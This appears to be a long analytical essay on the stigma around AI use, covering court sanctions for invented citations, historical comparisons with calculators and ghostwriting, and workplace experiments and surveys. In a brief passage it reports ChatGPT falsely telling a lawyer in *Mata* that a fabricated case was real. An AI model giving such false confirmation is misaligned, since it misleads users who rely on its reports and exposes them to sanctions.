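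Fear of exposure has led some lawyers to lie. One told a federal appeals court three times that AI "was not used" in a brief, then said that it might have been. The court suspended the two lawyers involved from practising before it for six months, citing their repeated lack of candour. Courts have treated honest lawyers more gently. In a Wyoming case, the judge counted a lawyer's honesty in his favour, though the lawyer still lost his permission to appear in the case and paid $3,000. This leniency gives lawyers a reason to own up that public ridicule does not.

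Many lawyers may not expect to be wrong. AFP describes a lawyer whose clerk had found fabricated quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them, then filed the brief without reading it because he believed the new version was accurate. The judge fined him $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course. One of the lawyers in *Mata* had asked ChatGPT whether a fake case was real, and it answered that the case was real. Both men had seen a reason for doubt, but they went back to the tool that had made the mistake.

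### Bad work or the tool?

In the courts and the software projects, people faced punishment mainly for incorrect work, whereas the workplace penalties described earlier usually fall on anyone known to have used AI. The two kinds of penalty therefore encourage different behaviour.

Suppose AI saves a lawyer 10 units of effort on a brief, and checking every citation takes 3. An unchecked brief has a 60 per cent chance of containing an invented case, and a checked one has a 5 per cent chance. Being ridiculed is as bad for the lawyer as 8 units of effort. The table shows what the lawyer can expect to gain if colleagues ridicule nobody, everyone who uses AI, or only those whose briefs turn out to contain invented cases.

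| What the lawyer does | No ridicule | Ridicule for using AI | Ridicule for invented cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses AI without checking | 10 | 2 | 5.2 |
| Uses AI and checks | 7 | −1 | 6.6 |
| Does not use AI | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without ridicule, the lawyer's best choice is to use AI without checking its output. Ridiculing lawyers for any use of AI leaves careless use as the best choice and makes careful use the worst, because the lawyer who checks does extra work and suffers the same scorn. Ridiculing them for citing invented cases makes checking the best choice. Both kinds of ridicule carry the same penalty, so the improvement comes entirely from what lawyers are mocked for.

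Mocking the tool can also lead people to reject good work. Stenberg's *ignore the slop*, from October 2026, describes critics of AI who urge him to ignore any report made with its help. He replies that the reports are now usually correct, and that ignoring a real vulnerability would leave curl's users exposed. In May 2025, he had said that he had not seen a single valid report made with AI. By February 2026, AI tools had helped his team find more than 100 bugs that other methods had missed. A lasting stigma based on his first impression would have been wrong within a year, but a rule against false reports would not have needed to change.

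Even ridicule for bad work has little effect on people who overrely on AI without knowing it. Stenberg thought many of the people reporting bugs to curl were in this position, because AI companies' marketing had tricked them into believing a chatbot could find security flaws for them. The kind of ridicule Bender and Hanna defend might help, since it attacks the false belief without humiliating the people who hold it, but nobody has tested whether it makes users more careful.

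## What happened to the stigma on calculators and on ghostwriting?

Chatbots are too new for anyone to know whether the stigma on using them will last, but two older kinds of help attracted similar objections. Teachers feared that pupils would rely too heavily on pocket calculators. Critics have long accused people who sign text written by ghostwriters of claiming work they did not do. The objection to calculators largely turned into rules about when pupils may use them. Ghostwriting is still respectable in some fields and disgraceful in others, where it often continues in secret.

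### How the crutch became a classroom tool

Early pocket calculators cost hundreds of dollars, but by 1976 some models sold for as little as $8, according to the National Education Policy Center. By then, American schools had largely returned to teaching basic skills, after the "new math" of the 1960s had emphasised the structure of mathematics. Cheap calculators reopened the dispute between the two approaches. *Computational Skill Is Passe* (1974), by the editorial panel of The Mathematics Teacher, predicted that nearly everyone would soon have a calculator. It noted that many teachers and students already doubted whether fast, accurate arithmetic deserved so much teaching and testing.

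Most teachers at the time seem to have objected more to early use of calculators than to calculators themselves. *The Use of the Mini Calculator in the Classroom* (1977) describes a small survey of Canadian teachers, in which 67 of 97 would let Grade 11 pupils, who are about 16, use calculators in public exams. But of the 80 teachers who said when pupils should start using them, 59 chose Grades 9 to 11 and only 7 chose Grades 4 to 6. Even among teachers of Grades 4 to 6, 9 of 16 would have waited until Grade 9 or later.

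It was harder to decide whether pupils who had fallen behind should use calculators. A calculator might let them attempt interesting problems at last, or it might keep them from ever learning their multiplication tables. In Delta-K's *Editor's Report on Calculator Questionnaire* (1977), the Alberta teachers who responded disagreed on this question, though most would allow calculators in tests of problem-solving.

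The National Council of Teachers of Mathematics (NCTM), the main professional body for American maths teachers, supported calculators early. Its *Calculators in the Classroom* (1979) encouraged teachers to use them but insisted that pupils would still have to learn to compute. By February 1991, NCTM wanted calculators in every grade for classwork, homework and tests, according to *Calculator Use and Incorporation in the Mathematics Classroom*. In an article from the College Board's archive, Joan Countryman and Elizabeth Wilson, who worked at a school in Philadelphia, called the calculator "a tool, rather than a crutch" and said it spared pupils drudgery and gave them time to explore.

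Not all teachers agreed. In April 1986 the textbook author John Saxon led a protest outside NCTM's conference in Washington, according to Mathematical Mysteries. The protesters warned that young children would become "calcuholics", a mocking label much like "lazy" for people who use chatbots. But one of their signs read "Turn off until upper grades", an age limit close to what the Canadian teachers had wanted.

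The dispute continued for decades. In an essay that NCTM published after American pupils did poorly in an international comparison, the writer acknowledged that many people blamed calculators for a "dumbing down" of mathematics. Some in California wanted to ban them from elementary schools. *NCTM Elaborates on Position on the Use of Calculators in Classrooms* (Cavanagh, 2005) reported that NCTM's board, after years of such criticism, had approved a statement that year stressing "balance" between calculators and pencil and paper. Ten years later, *Calculator Use in Elementary Grades* (NCTM, 2015) still recommended calculators for young children, as an aid that should not replace other ways of calculating.

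### What exams allowed

Exam boards had to decide exactly which sums a pupil should be able to do unaided. In 1988 the College Board, which runs the SAT university admissions test in the United States, was considering whether to allow calculators. *A Survey of the Use of Hand Calculators and Microcomputers in College Mathematics Classes* (Kupin and Whittington, 1988) describes a poll of college mathematics teachers that the Board sponsored.

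For years the College Board allowed calculators throughout the SAT's maths section, but in 2016 it split the section into one part with calculators and one without, according to the test-preparation company Prep Expert. It allowed calculators throughout again when it moved the test onto computers. Shame about calculators doesn't seem to have driven these decisions. If it had, we would expect the rules to have loosened steadily as calculators became ordinary, but the board tightened them in 2016, when calculators were already ordinary.

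In England, by contrast, the education minister Elizabeth Truss announced in 2012 that calculators would be banned from all maths tests for eleven-year-olds from 2014. One of the three tests had previously allowed them, according to Headteacher Update's *Calculators banned from key stage 2 maths tests*. The curriculum suggested introducing calculators at the age of seven, and 98 per cent of ten-year-olds were allowed to use them in maths lessons, according to WiredGov's *Government bans calculators in tests for 11-year-olds* (2012). Any remaining stigma had clearly not kept calculators out of English primary schools.

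Truss expected banning calculators from primary maths tests to "reduce the dependency on them in the classroom", according to NFER's *Subtracting calculators from maths tests doesn’t add up*. The idea was that teachers would make pupils practise what the test required. BBC News' *Government bans calculators from primary maths tests* quotes Christine Blower, who led a teachers' union, calling the ban "a retrograde step". Tes' *Banning calculators in primary schools a ‘backward step’, academics warn* (2014) reported that academics from Oxford, Cambridge and King's College London also objected.

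It would be hard to tell from later test results whether Truss was right, because the government was also rewriting the primary curriculum. Its draft postponed calculators until late primary school, so better arithmetic could have come from the new lessons rather than the new test.

### Did pupils become dependent?

In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined the results of 79 studies, most of which compared pupils who used calculators with pupils who did not. About half of the studies had found no significant difference in achievement, but the combined results suggested that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching became slightly better at working with pencil and paper. In Grade 4, however, when pupils are nine or ten, sustained calculator use seemed to hold back the basic skills of average pupils.

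Aimee Ellington reached a similar conclusion in 2003 from 54 studies, building on her doctoral thesis, *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (2000). Pupils improved at routine operations and problem-solving when calculators were an integral part of both teaching and testing, which Drijvers also notes in a later review. Results were mixed when pupils had to take the tests without a calculator, but calculators did not hinder the development of their skills. NCTM's research brief *Calculator Use* also reports no harm to skills from using simple, scientific, graphing or algebra-capable calculators in maths teaching.

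The tests without calculators matter most, because a pupil who does better with a calculator may still depend on it. On that evidence, calculators did not generally produce the dependence critics feared. The Grade 4 result gives some support to the teachers who wanted to delay calculator use, though many of them would have waited much longer.

These studies cannot show whether shame played any part, since they did not compare pupils who felt embarrassed about calculators with pupils who did not. In the classrooms they describe, teachers decided when calculators were used and pupils kept practising by hand. Instruction and explicit rules are therefore a more likely safeguard than stigma. A rule can require a child to multiply by hand in one lesson and allow a calculator for a statistics project, whereas a child who has learned only that calculators are for lazy people has no way to tell the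 two tasks apart.

The Education Endowment Foundation's *What maths teachers need to know about pupils using calculators* recommends that primary pupils use calculators regularly but not every day, and that older pupils have them more often so that they learn to decide when a calculator is worth using.

People may also have stopped worrying about losing some skills because they no longer needed them. An accountant who has forgotten long division relies on a calculator completely, but she overrelies on it only if forgetting it harms her or her clients. Part of the stigma could therefore have faded without anyone becoming more careful.

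### Where the calculator comparison fails

In one of England's old calculator questions, pupils had to work out how much money Dev collected by selling 23 tickets at £2.75 each. A pupil with a calculator still has to realise that she needs to multiply, which gives £63.25. If she types 27.5 by mistake, the screen will show 632.5, but she will see the mistake at once if she knows that 23 times 3 is 69.

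A calculator almost never makes a mistake, and users can catch most of their own mistakes with a rough estimate, such as by rounding £2.75 to £3. A chatbot can misread the question or invent a fact, and there may be no rough estimate to check its answer against. Nobody can estimate whether a court decision exists, so the lawyers in *Mata* needed to look the cases up, which takes more work than rounding a price.

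A calculator also does a narrower job than a chatbot. The pupil still has to work out what to multiply, whereas a chatbot will answer the whole question, including the part the teacher most wanted the pupil to think about. This may be why the calculator meta-analyses showed no general loss of unaided skill like the one Bastani and colleagues found with unrestricted AI. Calculators that do algebra are closer to chatbots, but the user still has to enter an equation.

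Calculators' narrow function also made them easy to regulate, which helped schools find workable rules. A teacher can see a calculator on a desk, and "no calculators in Part 1" leaves little room for argument. A ban on AI in an essay has to cover research, outlining, grammar and translation, and a teacher cannot see whether students use it at home. So the fading of the calculator stigma is weak evidence that people will learn to use chatbots well once they stop being ashamed of them.

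### Where ghostwriting is accepted, and where lawyers dispute it

Ghostwriting resembles chatbot use more closely than calculator use does, because it can replace the whole task and leave no trace. It carries little stigma in politics and publishing. Ted Sorensen helped write John F. Kennedy's speeches, and J. R. Moehringer wrote openly in *The New Yorker* about ghostwriting Prince Harry's memoir, *Spare*. Audiences expect a politician to mean the words of a speech and answer for them, but not necessarily to have written them, and readers buy a prince's memoir to learn about his life.

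American lawyers have argued for decades about whether a lawyer may secretly write court documents for someone who appears in court without one. People who cannot afford full representation sometimes pay for help with a single document. In 1978 the American Bar Association (ABA), the national lawyers' organisation, objected to extensive hidden help that let such a person "falsely" appear to be without help, according to the Tennessee Board of Professional Responsibility's *2007-F-153* (2007).

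In 1987, New York City's bar association explained the objection to lawyers' ghostwriting, according to *Ethics of Ghost Lawyering* in the New York Legal Ethics Reporter. Judges read documents from unrepresented people more generously and make an extra effort to protect their rights. If a lawyer has secretly written the document, the court wastes that effort and the other side is at an unfair disadvantage. The association wanted such documents to carry the words "Prepared by Counsel", which would reveal the help without naming the lawyer.

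The American Bar Association (ABA) reversed its position in *Undisclosed Legal Assistance to Pro Se Litigants* (2007), which allows lawyers to give this help without telling the court. According to a summary by the law firm McGuireWoods, the ABA reasoned that hidden help is "not material to the merits" of a case. The ABA also rejected the worry about special treatment, and one commentator it drew on pointed out that a judge who sees a well-drafted document can stop making allowances.

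*Committee on Professional Ethics Opinion 742*, from the New York County Lawyers' Association (NYCLA), treats the ABA's reversal as part of a wider trend towards acceptance. But Slomowitz (2014), writing for lawyers in Wisconsin, warned that courts which acknowledged ghostwriting still took "a dim view" of it and cited lawyers' duty of candor. A practice can therefore still carry a stigma among a profession's readers after the profession itself has accepted it.

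The ABA's argument works less well for AI. A judge can assess a legal argument without knowing who wrote it, but an invented precedent looks as sound as a real one until somebody checks it. A lawyer who ghostwrites a document is still bound by professional rules and can be punished for inventing a case. Those rules don't apply to a chatbot, and hundreds of the American decisions in Charlotin's list of AI hallucinations involve people who represented themselves.

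### What happened to ghosts in medical journals?

Medicine condemns ghostwriting much more strongly. Drug companies hire firms to plan and write articles about their products, and a professor may then put their name on an article someone else mostly wrote. In *What Should Be Done To Tackle Ghostwriting in the Medical Literature?*, Gøtzsche calls this scientific misconduct. He argues that respected names give papers credibility and that some professors would sign almost anything for enough money.

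A doctor who reads a drug trial cannot repeat it, so she relies partly on the people who vouch for it. Hidden commercial influence can affect what she prescribes. *A portrait of commissioned literature* (Bernisson, 2026) recounts how a court case revealed in 2009 that the *Australasian Journal of Bone and Joint Medicine*, owned by the publisher Elsevier, had printed articles that were essentially disguised advertisements for the drug Vioxx.

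Journals responded with rules about who counts as an author, and some also made authors state what each of them had contributed. Two surveys give a rough before and after. *Prevalence of articles with honorary authors and ghost authors in peer-reviewed medical journals* (Flanagin and colleagues, 1998) surveyed 809 authors about articles published in 1996. Their answers suggested that 11.5 per cent of the articles had a ghost author, an unnamed person who had contributed substantially. A repeat of the survey put the figure at 7.9 per cent for 2008, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Ghost guardians* (2011).

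That is a fall of almost a third, but the rules may not have caused it. In 2008, ghost authors were no rarer in journals that required authors to list their contributions than in those that did not. The first survey also included three smaller journals that published supplements, while the second covered only six leading titles. The researchers acknowledged that stigma might stop authors from admitting to a ghost. If ghostwriting became more shameful between 1996 and 2008, fewer authors would admit to it even if just as many did it.

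Professional medical writers also reported less hidden authorship. In surveys, they said journals had left 62 per cent of their contributions unacknowledged in 2005 and 42 per cent in 2008. The Scholarly Kitchen first presented these figures as shares of all publications, until a reader pointed out that they covered only work by professional writers. Since authors and writers both reported a decline, hidden authorship probably did become less common, but it was still widespread in the writers' work in 2008.

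Records show more ghost authorship than either group admitted. *Ghost Authorship in Industry-Initiated Randomised Trials* (Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2007) compared the plans for 44 drug-industry trials, approved by Danish ethics committees in 1994 and 1995, with the published papers. It looked for anyone who had written the plan, analysed the data or written the paper but was not mentioned in the paper.

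| Evidence | What it measured | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Flanagin and colleagues, articles from 1996 | Authors reported an unnamed contributor | 11.5% |
| Repeat survey, articles from 2008 | Authors reported an unnamed contributor | 7.9% |
| Medical writers, 2008 | Writers' contributions without acknowledgement | 42% |
| Gøtzsche and colleagues, trials approved in 1994–95 | Records showed an unnamed contributor | 75% |

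The 75 per cent figure covers only industry trials, where ghosts should be most common, so it does not directly correct the 11.5 per cent figure. Most of the people left out were statisticians rather than writers. Wager (2007), in *Authors, Ghosts, Damned Lies, and Statisticians*, points out that the definition covered all three jobs. Leaving a statistician off a paper hides something important from readers, but it is a different offence from signing a text that someone else wrote.

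Acknowledgements have since become common, though far from universal. Bernisson collected 29,911 commissioned medical papers, of which 25,423 (85 per cent) acknowledged a medical writer. Bernisson found most of them by searching for such acknowledgements, so that share can't be applied to commissioned papers in general. The 4,784 papers that came from the writing companies' own websites and from documents released in lawsuits are a better guide. Only 18 per cent of them acknowledged a writing company, and 33.6 per cent listed one among the authors' affiliations, so at least 48 per cent named a company in neither place. Some of these companies also carry out research, so a missing acknowledgement does not prove that anyone ghostwrote the paper.

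Condemnation and disclosure rules therefore seem to have brought some ghostwriting into the open without ending the rest. Two editors of the journal *Neurology* tried a more welcoming rule, which requires a medical writer who produced the first draft to be listed as an author, with full disclosure. The writer gets credit, and readers learn who paid for the work.

Where ghost authorship is rarer, people may overestimate it. *And the credit goes to …* reports a survey of social scientists in which about 3.4 per cent of 1,878 papers had a ghost author. The respondents believed that ghost authorship was more common than that. Secrecy can make a practice look rarer than it is, as in the earlier example of an office where most AI users hide their use, but a well-known scandal can make it look more common.

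### Who pays for essays?

Universities treat ghostwriting as cheating because a degree is supposed to certify what the student can do. Curtis (2021), in *1 in 10 university students getting away with online cheating*, asks whether we would want an injection from a nurse who had paid someone to write her assignment on measuring doses.

In ordinary surveys, only 2 to 4 per cent of Australian students admitted to submitting someone else's work. Curtis and his colleagues suspected that many students lied even when surveys were anonymous, so they surveyed 4,098 students at 12 institutions. They told half of them that more truthful answers would earn a larger donation to a charity of their choice, and explained how they would judge truthfulness. These students were two and a half times as likely as the others to admit to buying an assignment.

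The researchers also asked students to estimate how many others cheated and how many cheats would admit it. If 2 per cent admit to buying essays and students think that one cheat in four would admit it, the true rate would be about 8 per cent. Curtis and his colleagues combined such estimates with the admissions and concluded that 8 per cent of students had paid someone to write an assignment. *Moving beyond self-reports to estimate the prevalence of commercial contract cheating*, their published paper, also reports that 11.4 per cent had obtained pre-written work from commercial file-sharing sites. These estimates partly depend on students' guesses about each other, which may be too harsh, but the higher admission rate among students with the incentive does not depend on those guesses.

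More than 95 per cent of the students who cheated were not caught. If a bought essay is worth 10 units to a student and the chance of getting caught is 5 per cent, the penalty has to exceed 200 units for the expected punishment to outweigh the benefit. Yet about 92 per cent of students had not paid for an assignment. Fear of punishment can hardly explain all of that restraint. Some students presumably wanted to learn or thought cheating was wrong, and others could not afford it. Stigma may have held some back by making them feel ashamed, even if nobody would find out.

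The stigma on ghostwriting did not deter all students equally. Those whose first language was not English were three times as likely to admit to this kind of cheating. They may have bought essays because they struggled with English, which shame could not fix. Curtis recommends more help with English as well as better detection.

Governments also tried to stop companies from selling essays to students. Australia made it illegal to provide these services, but Curtis says the ban did little to reduce their appeal. Carrigan's *Have LLMs destroyed essay mills?* points out that England followed in 2022, only months before the release of ChatGPT. By March 2023, experts expected chatbots to threaten the trade far more than the law had, according to Times Higher Education's *Essay mills 'under threat from rise of ChatGPT'* (2023).

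They appear to have been right. Satariano and Mozur (2026) report in *Kenyans Did College Students’ Homework For Years. Then A.I. Arrived* that thousands of Kenyans once made a living writing essays for students overseas. One of them, Mr Bundi, estimates that he wrote more than 2,500 in 12 years, sometimes three in a day, while working on his own degree in public health. The work has now disappeared, but many of the customers seem to have replaced a paid writer with a chatbot, so the decline does not mean that students have become more honest.

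### Where the ghostwriter comparison fails

The collapse of this trade points to the difference in price between a ghostwriter and a chatbot. A student had to find a writer, pay and wait, so most people couldn't hire one for every piece of homework. Someone with a chatbot can hand over a paragraph, an email or a single sentence at no extra cost. Ghostwriting could survive a strong stigma without becoming universal because its price also limited it, whereas only stigma limits the use of AI.

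Ghostwriters can also reveal what they do. Bundi spoke to reporters, and medical writers answered surveys about their unacknowledged work. Lawsuits have exposed companies' lists of the articles they had commissioned. Anyone who hires a ghostwriter has to trust that person, perhaps for years, not to sell the story or demand more money. People who use a chatbot don't take that risk. The company that runs it may keep a record of the conversation, but a teacher or an employer usually cannot see a personal account.

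A ghostwriter can also sometimes act as a check on the client. Moehringer could interview Prince Harry and argue with him about what belonged in his memoir. A ghostwriter who knows something about the subject can refuse to write something false, whereas a chatbot may add false claims unasked. However, part of what makes medical ghostwriting wrong has no close equivalent in ordinary AI use. It deprives the hidden writer of credit and conceals the involvement of a company that wants to sell a drug. A scientist who uses a chatbot to tidy her English deprives no writer of credit and normally has no sponsor to conceal.

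### What makes a stigma fade or go underground?

Three conditions seem to explain most of the differences between these cases: how easily others can detect the help, whether the audience is entitled to assume there was none, and whether the work is supposed to prove a skill.

| Case | Easy to detect? | May the audience assume no hidden help? | Does it certify a skill? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
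| Calculator in everyday work | Yes | No | No | Little stigma left |
| Calculator in an arithmetic test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Open ban that works |
| Politician's speech | Sometimes | No | No | Accepted |
| Unrepresented person's court filing | Sometimes | Disputed | No | Disputed |
| Medical article | Rarely | Yes | Partly | Condemned, continues in secret |
| University essay | Rarely | Yes | Yes | Condemned, continues in secret |

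Cases that differ mainly in one respect help to show what each condition does. A shop assistant and a child in an arithmetic test may use the same calculator, but only the child is supposed to show that she can multiply. Memoirs and medical articles can both be ghostwritten, and neither is a test of prose, but readers of a medical article rely on the named authors to vouch for the data. Essays written at home and in an exam hall test the same skill, but an invigilator can stop students in the hall from getting help.

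A stigma can fade even if the help stays invisible, as long as the audience has no claim to unaided work. An institution has little need for shame when the audience has such a claim and the help is easy to detect, because it can enforce an open rule. Stigma and secrecy persist together when people feel entitled to unaided work but cannot tell whether they are getting it. Six cases chosen after the fact cannot prove this pattern, and money and professional interests also matter, but the pattern fits what has happened to AI so far.

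Using AI to write computer code is much like using a calculator. Engineers can run and test the code, few people expect its author to have typed every line, and Butler and colleagues found no penalty for AI use among engineers at Microsoft. Using AI to write scientific papers resembles medical ghostwriting, because readers expect disclosure but authors seldom provide it.

An office report is harder to classify. Its readers mainly need it to be right, as with a speech or a court filing. But managers also use reports to judge who deserves a promotion, so the report informally certifies its author's ability, as Reif, Larrick and Soll's argument about lost information implies. As long as managers use reports for both purposes, an employee can reasonably think she need not disclose AI help, and her manager can just as reasonably feel deceived. Lawyers had a similar disagreement about ghostwritten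 court filings, and the ABA took 29 years to reverse its position.

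## Is the stigma fading as AI use becomes normal?

Lawyers took decades to change their minds about ghostwriting, but software engineers may be getting used to AI much faster. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) looked for a penalty for using AI among Microsoft engineers, nearly all of whom already wrote code with it, and did not find one.

### What Microsoft's engineers thought of AI-assisted code

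In October and November 2025, 447 engineers each reviewed the same four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs, for a total of 1,788 reviews. The code supposedly came from two engineers at Level 1, the lowest grade in the study (Reese and Skylar), and two principal engineers (Leslie and Pat). One author at each level had supposedly used AI. Each commit message, the note that describes a change to the code, included a sentence stating whether the author had used AI. The researchers matched authors, AI use and code at random for each reviewer.

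Reviewers rated the code's quality, readability and security, then the author's competence and laziness, and said whether they would recommend the author for a job. The AI label made no detectable difference to any of these ratings. For competence, Cohen's *d* was −0.07, too small to distinguish from chance.

The study was large enough that it would almost certainly have detected an average penalty as big as the one Gai and colleagues found at another technology company. That penalty would have been about 0.28 on the competence scale Butler and colleagues used, and their results are compatible with a penalty of at most 0.13. A penalty almost half as large could therefore still exist at Microsoft.

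The same reviewers did penalise junior authors. When a Level 1 engineer had supposedly written the code, they rated it lower in quality, less readable and less secure, and rated the author less skilful and more likely to give up easily. They rated junior authors 0.18 lower in competence. Senior reviewers were no harsher on junior authors than other reviewers were, and using AI did not lower junior authors' ratings any more than senior authors'.

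Butler and colleagues think the AI penalty was absent because the engineers were so used to AI. Almost all of them (97.8 per cent) used it to write code, 55 per cent often or always, and 81 per cent used it to review code. They were also very comfortable with managers and colleagues knowing that they wrote code with AI, at 6.2 on a seven-point scale.

### What could the experiment have missed?

The researchers did not check whether each reviewer had noticed the AI label. Some clearly had, because reviewers mentioned AI in 28 of 238 comments on code with the label, compared with 7 of 236 on code without it. If only half of them noticed, a penalty of 0.28 among those who did would shrink to an average of 0.14 across all reviewers, close to the largest the results allow.

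The comparison between the two labels was not entirely even, because the author's job title was easier to see than the AI label. The title stayed at the top of the screen, and after every review the researchers asked what level the author was, but they didn't ask a similar question about AI.

All the participants worked for one company, which sells AI coding tools and employed four of the seven researchers. Participants emailed in their results, so anyone who disapproved of AI might have hesitated to show it. The researchers did not preregister the study, meaning they did not publish a plan for the analysis in advance. This leaves more room to pick a favourable result, although the label made no difference on any measure.

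The experiment also covered only code that a person had written with AI's help. Reviewers might be less forgiving of someone who submits code that an AI agent wrote alone. Because the code's authors had gender-neutral names and pictures, the experiment could not test whether women at Microsoft face the larger penalty that Gai and colleagues found.

### Does using AI change people's minds?

Schilke and Reimann expect the loss of trust to persist as AI spreads, because even people who liked technology had less trust in those who disclosed using AI. Gai and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, since the penalty was 0.46 among reviewers who had not adopted AI and only 0.02 among those who had. Both predictions infer how opinions will change from differences between people at one time.

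Gai's results show why that is risky. Using AI may have made the adopters more tolerant, or they may have adopted it because they never objected. The table shows roughly how the average penalty would change in each case as more reviewers adopted AI.

| Share of reviewers who use AI | Average penalty if using AI changes minds | Average penalty if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 41% | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 70% | 0.15 | 0.28 |
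| 98% | 0.03 | 0.28 |

The Microsoft result is close to the bottom of the middle column, but it does not prove that anyone there changed their mind, because a company can also end up with tolerant engineers by hiring them. GeekWire reports that OpenAI, for example, increasingly looks for engineers who naturally work with AI tools. If other companies recruit the same way, the stigma could disappear from some workplaces and remain just as strong in others.

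Experience with AI does not always make people tolerant. The freelancers in Almog's study knew what it was like to have their AI use judged, yet they still rated others lower for using it. Norms can also vary by setting. Xia and colleagues interviewed a professor of digital business who had developed a course on using AI in research but felt the topic was unsuitable for a coffee morning.

A better test would be to give AI tools to some randomly chosen teams first, and measure how much people in all the teams penalise disclosed AI use before and after that. If the penalty fell only in the teams with the tools, using AI would be the likely cause. Repeating the same experiment with the same people every year would be simpler. It could not show why opinions changed, but it would distinguish a change of opinion from a change of staff. Butler and colleagues measured the penalty only once, so nobody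 knows whether Microsoft's engineers would have imposed one in 2022.

### What has changed since 2025?

The workplace software company WalkMe surveyed American workers about AI in 2025 and 2026. The share who admitted passing off AI-generated work as their own fell from 48.7 to 32.5 per cent, according to *Workers are lying less about AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The share who had pretended to know about AI in a meeting fell from 45.2 to 28.3 per cent.

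These drops are too large to be sampling error, but they do not measure the penalty. Workers may have become more open because colleagues judge them less. They may also have stopped thinking of AI-generated text as someone else's work, so fewer would admit to passing it off as their own even if their behavior had not changed.

WalkMe interprets its findings to mean that workers have become more comfortable with AI. In the 2026 survey, 90 per cent felt confident using it, although only 24.6 per cent said it worked on the first try. WalkMe's chief executive, Dan Adika, sees this as overconfidence. But people who report that AI often fails must notice at least some of its mistakes, so the figures do not show that they rely on it carelessly.

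Experiments in 2026 still found penalties outside software. Office workers in Atlassian's experiment were much less likely to recommend a colleague who had used AI, and patients thought less of doctors who used it. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), people in the United States and Britain found political outreach less acceptable when it involved AI, and thought worse of the organisation behind it. But they were no less willing to take part. None of these experiments repeats an earlier one closely enough to reveal a trend, and nobody seems to have tried the Microsoft design on lawyers, doctors or teachers.

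Some people are still ashamed of using AI. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026), one respondent "would probably be ashamed to admit using the tools", while others would disclose their use if they could explain how limited it was.

On LinkedIn, AI writing seems to bring more attention. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity*, ran 995,629 posts from June 2025 to February 2026 through a detector that scores AI involvement from 0 to 1. Posts that scored 0.1 higher than the same author's other posts received 1.5 per cent more reactions and comments. Authors whose AI use rose noticeably over the period gained 5.6 per cent more engagement per post, while those whose use fell lost 6.4 per cent.

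AI-assisted posts were longer, contained fewer links and more often asked readers to respond. These and other features accounted for 92 per cent of the association between AI assistance and higher engagement. The posts did not have to carry an AI label, so many readers may not have known that AI was used. Wu and colleagues cite a study of TikTok in which such labels reduced engagement. The LinkedIn results are therefore weak evidence that the stigma has faded, but they show that an author can rely more on AI without losing an audience.

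### When employers reward AI use

Some employees now have to prove that they use AI. Several technology companies have tracked how many tokens their staff consume. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and AI companies usually charge by the token. Roytburg (2026) reports in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* that a Meta employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" that ranked about 85,000 colleagues. Together they used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days.

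Amazon employees reportedly ran AI on trivial tasks to climb a similar leaderboard. Amazon had told them their token use would not affect performance reviews, but several worried that managers were watching anyway. Roytburg links this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target.

Employers can also consider AI use in performance reviews. According to Huxiu's *当Token成为绩效，员工被赶进新赛马场* (2026), a Chinese commentary on token rankings, Meta told employees that "AI-driven impact" would be a focus of their 2026 reviews. Impact need not be measured in tokens, but 26 employees sued Meta after it laid off nearly 8,000 people in May, alleging that the company had considered token use and kept counting tokens while people were on sick or maternity leave. Huxiu also describes Chinese technology workers who pay for AI themselves to keep up, some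 spending 2,000 yuan a month, about the rent for a room in Shanghai.

Amazon closed its leaderboard in May 2026 and revised its guidance for engineers in October. In the accompanying memo, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) puts the outcome of the work ahead of the choice of tools. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes him as writing that if AI does not help with someone's work, "that is a finding, not a failing". Terkowitz also called token counts "deeply flawed" as a measure of productivity.

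But he also encouraged managers to find out why the lightest AI users on their teams used it so little, and whether the heaviest users were producing more. Neely (2026), in *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)*, points out that the memo warns people who do not adopt AI that they are falling behind. An engineer who reports that AI did not help may therefore worry about being seen as one of them.

Other companies, including AT&T, Meta, Uber and Walmart, have begun to limit AI use because it costs too much (Constantin, 2026, *Tokenminimizing*). Recorded AI use could fall because of these limits or rise because of a leaderboard contest, so neither change would be evidence of whether the stigma is fading.

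Pressure to use AI also leads some people to exaggerate. *Employees are faking using AI at work to impress their bosses* (Hale, 2026) attributes the faking to fear, and *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, 2026) reports that employees also lie about how much AI has helped them. Press reports and company surveys like these show that the pressure exists, but they cannot show how common it is or whether it makes work worse. To test the effect on work, researchers would need to give usage targets to some randomly chosen teams and compare their work with that of teams without targets.

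Almog's model, extended earlier with a term for misplaced trust, suggests what they might find. A usage target works like a negative penalty. Suppose again that the AI is right 70 per cent of the time, and that each switch earns a worker credit worth 0.2 of a correct answer.

| Worker | Accuracy without a target | Accuracy with a target |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts the AI too little by 0.2 | 0.725 | 0.745 |
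| Trusts it the right amount | 0.745 | 0.725 |
| Trusts it too much by 0.2 | 0.725 | 0.700 |

The target helps the worker who was too wary of the AI and harms the other two. The worker who already trusted the AI too much now accepts all its answers, and so is right exactly as often as it is.

Meeting a target for AI use does not guarantee an employee credit for the work. In The Next Web's account, managers who had wanted staff to use AI then credited it with an employee's good work. Workers in that position have a reason to make their AI use visible in company records but play it down when they present the results.

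### Is there a stigma on not using AI?

If using AI becomes a sign of competence, people who hold back could start to look lazy or backward. There are hints of this in Reif, Larrick and Soll's hiring experiment, where managers who often used AI tended to favour candidates who did too.

Niszczota and Grützner warn that people who work without AI now face suspicion. Their experiment gives this only limited support. Participants doubted some workers' claims not to have used AI, but they still punished heavy users far more.

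The Microsoft experiment is a better test, because half of the authors had explicitly not used AI. Reviewers did not rate these authors as less competent. The results rule out a penalty larger than 0.06 for not using AI, which is about a third of the penalty for being junior. Writing one piece of code without AI therefore seems to have carried little or no stigma, even where almost everyone used AI.

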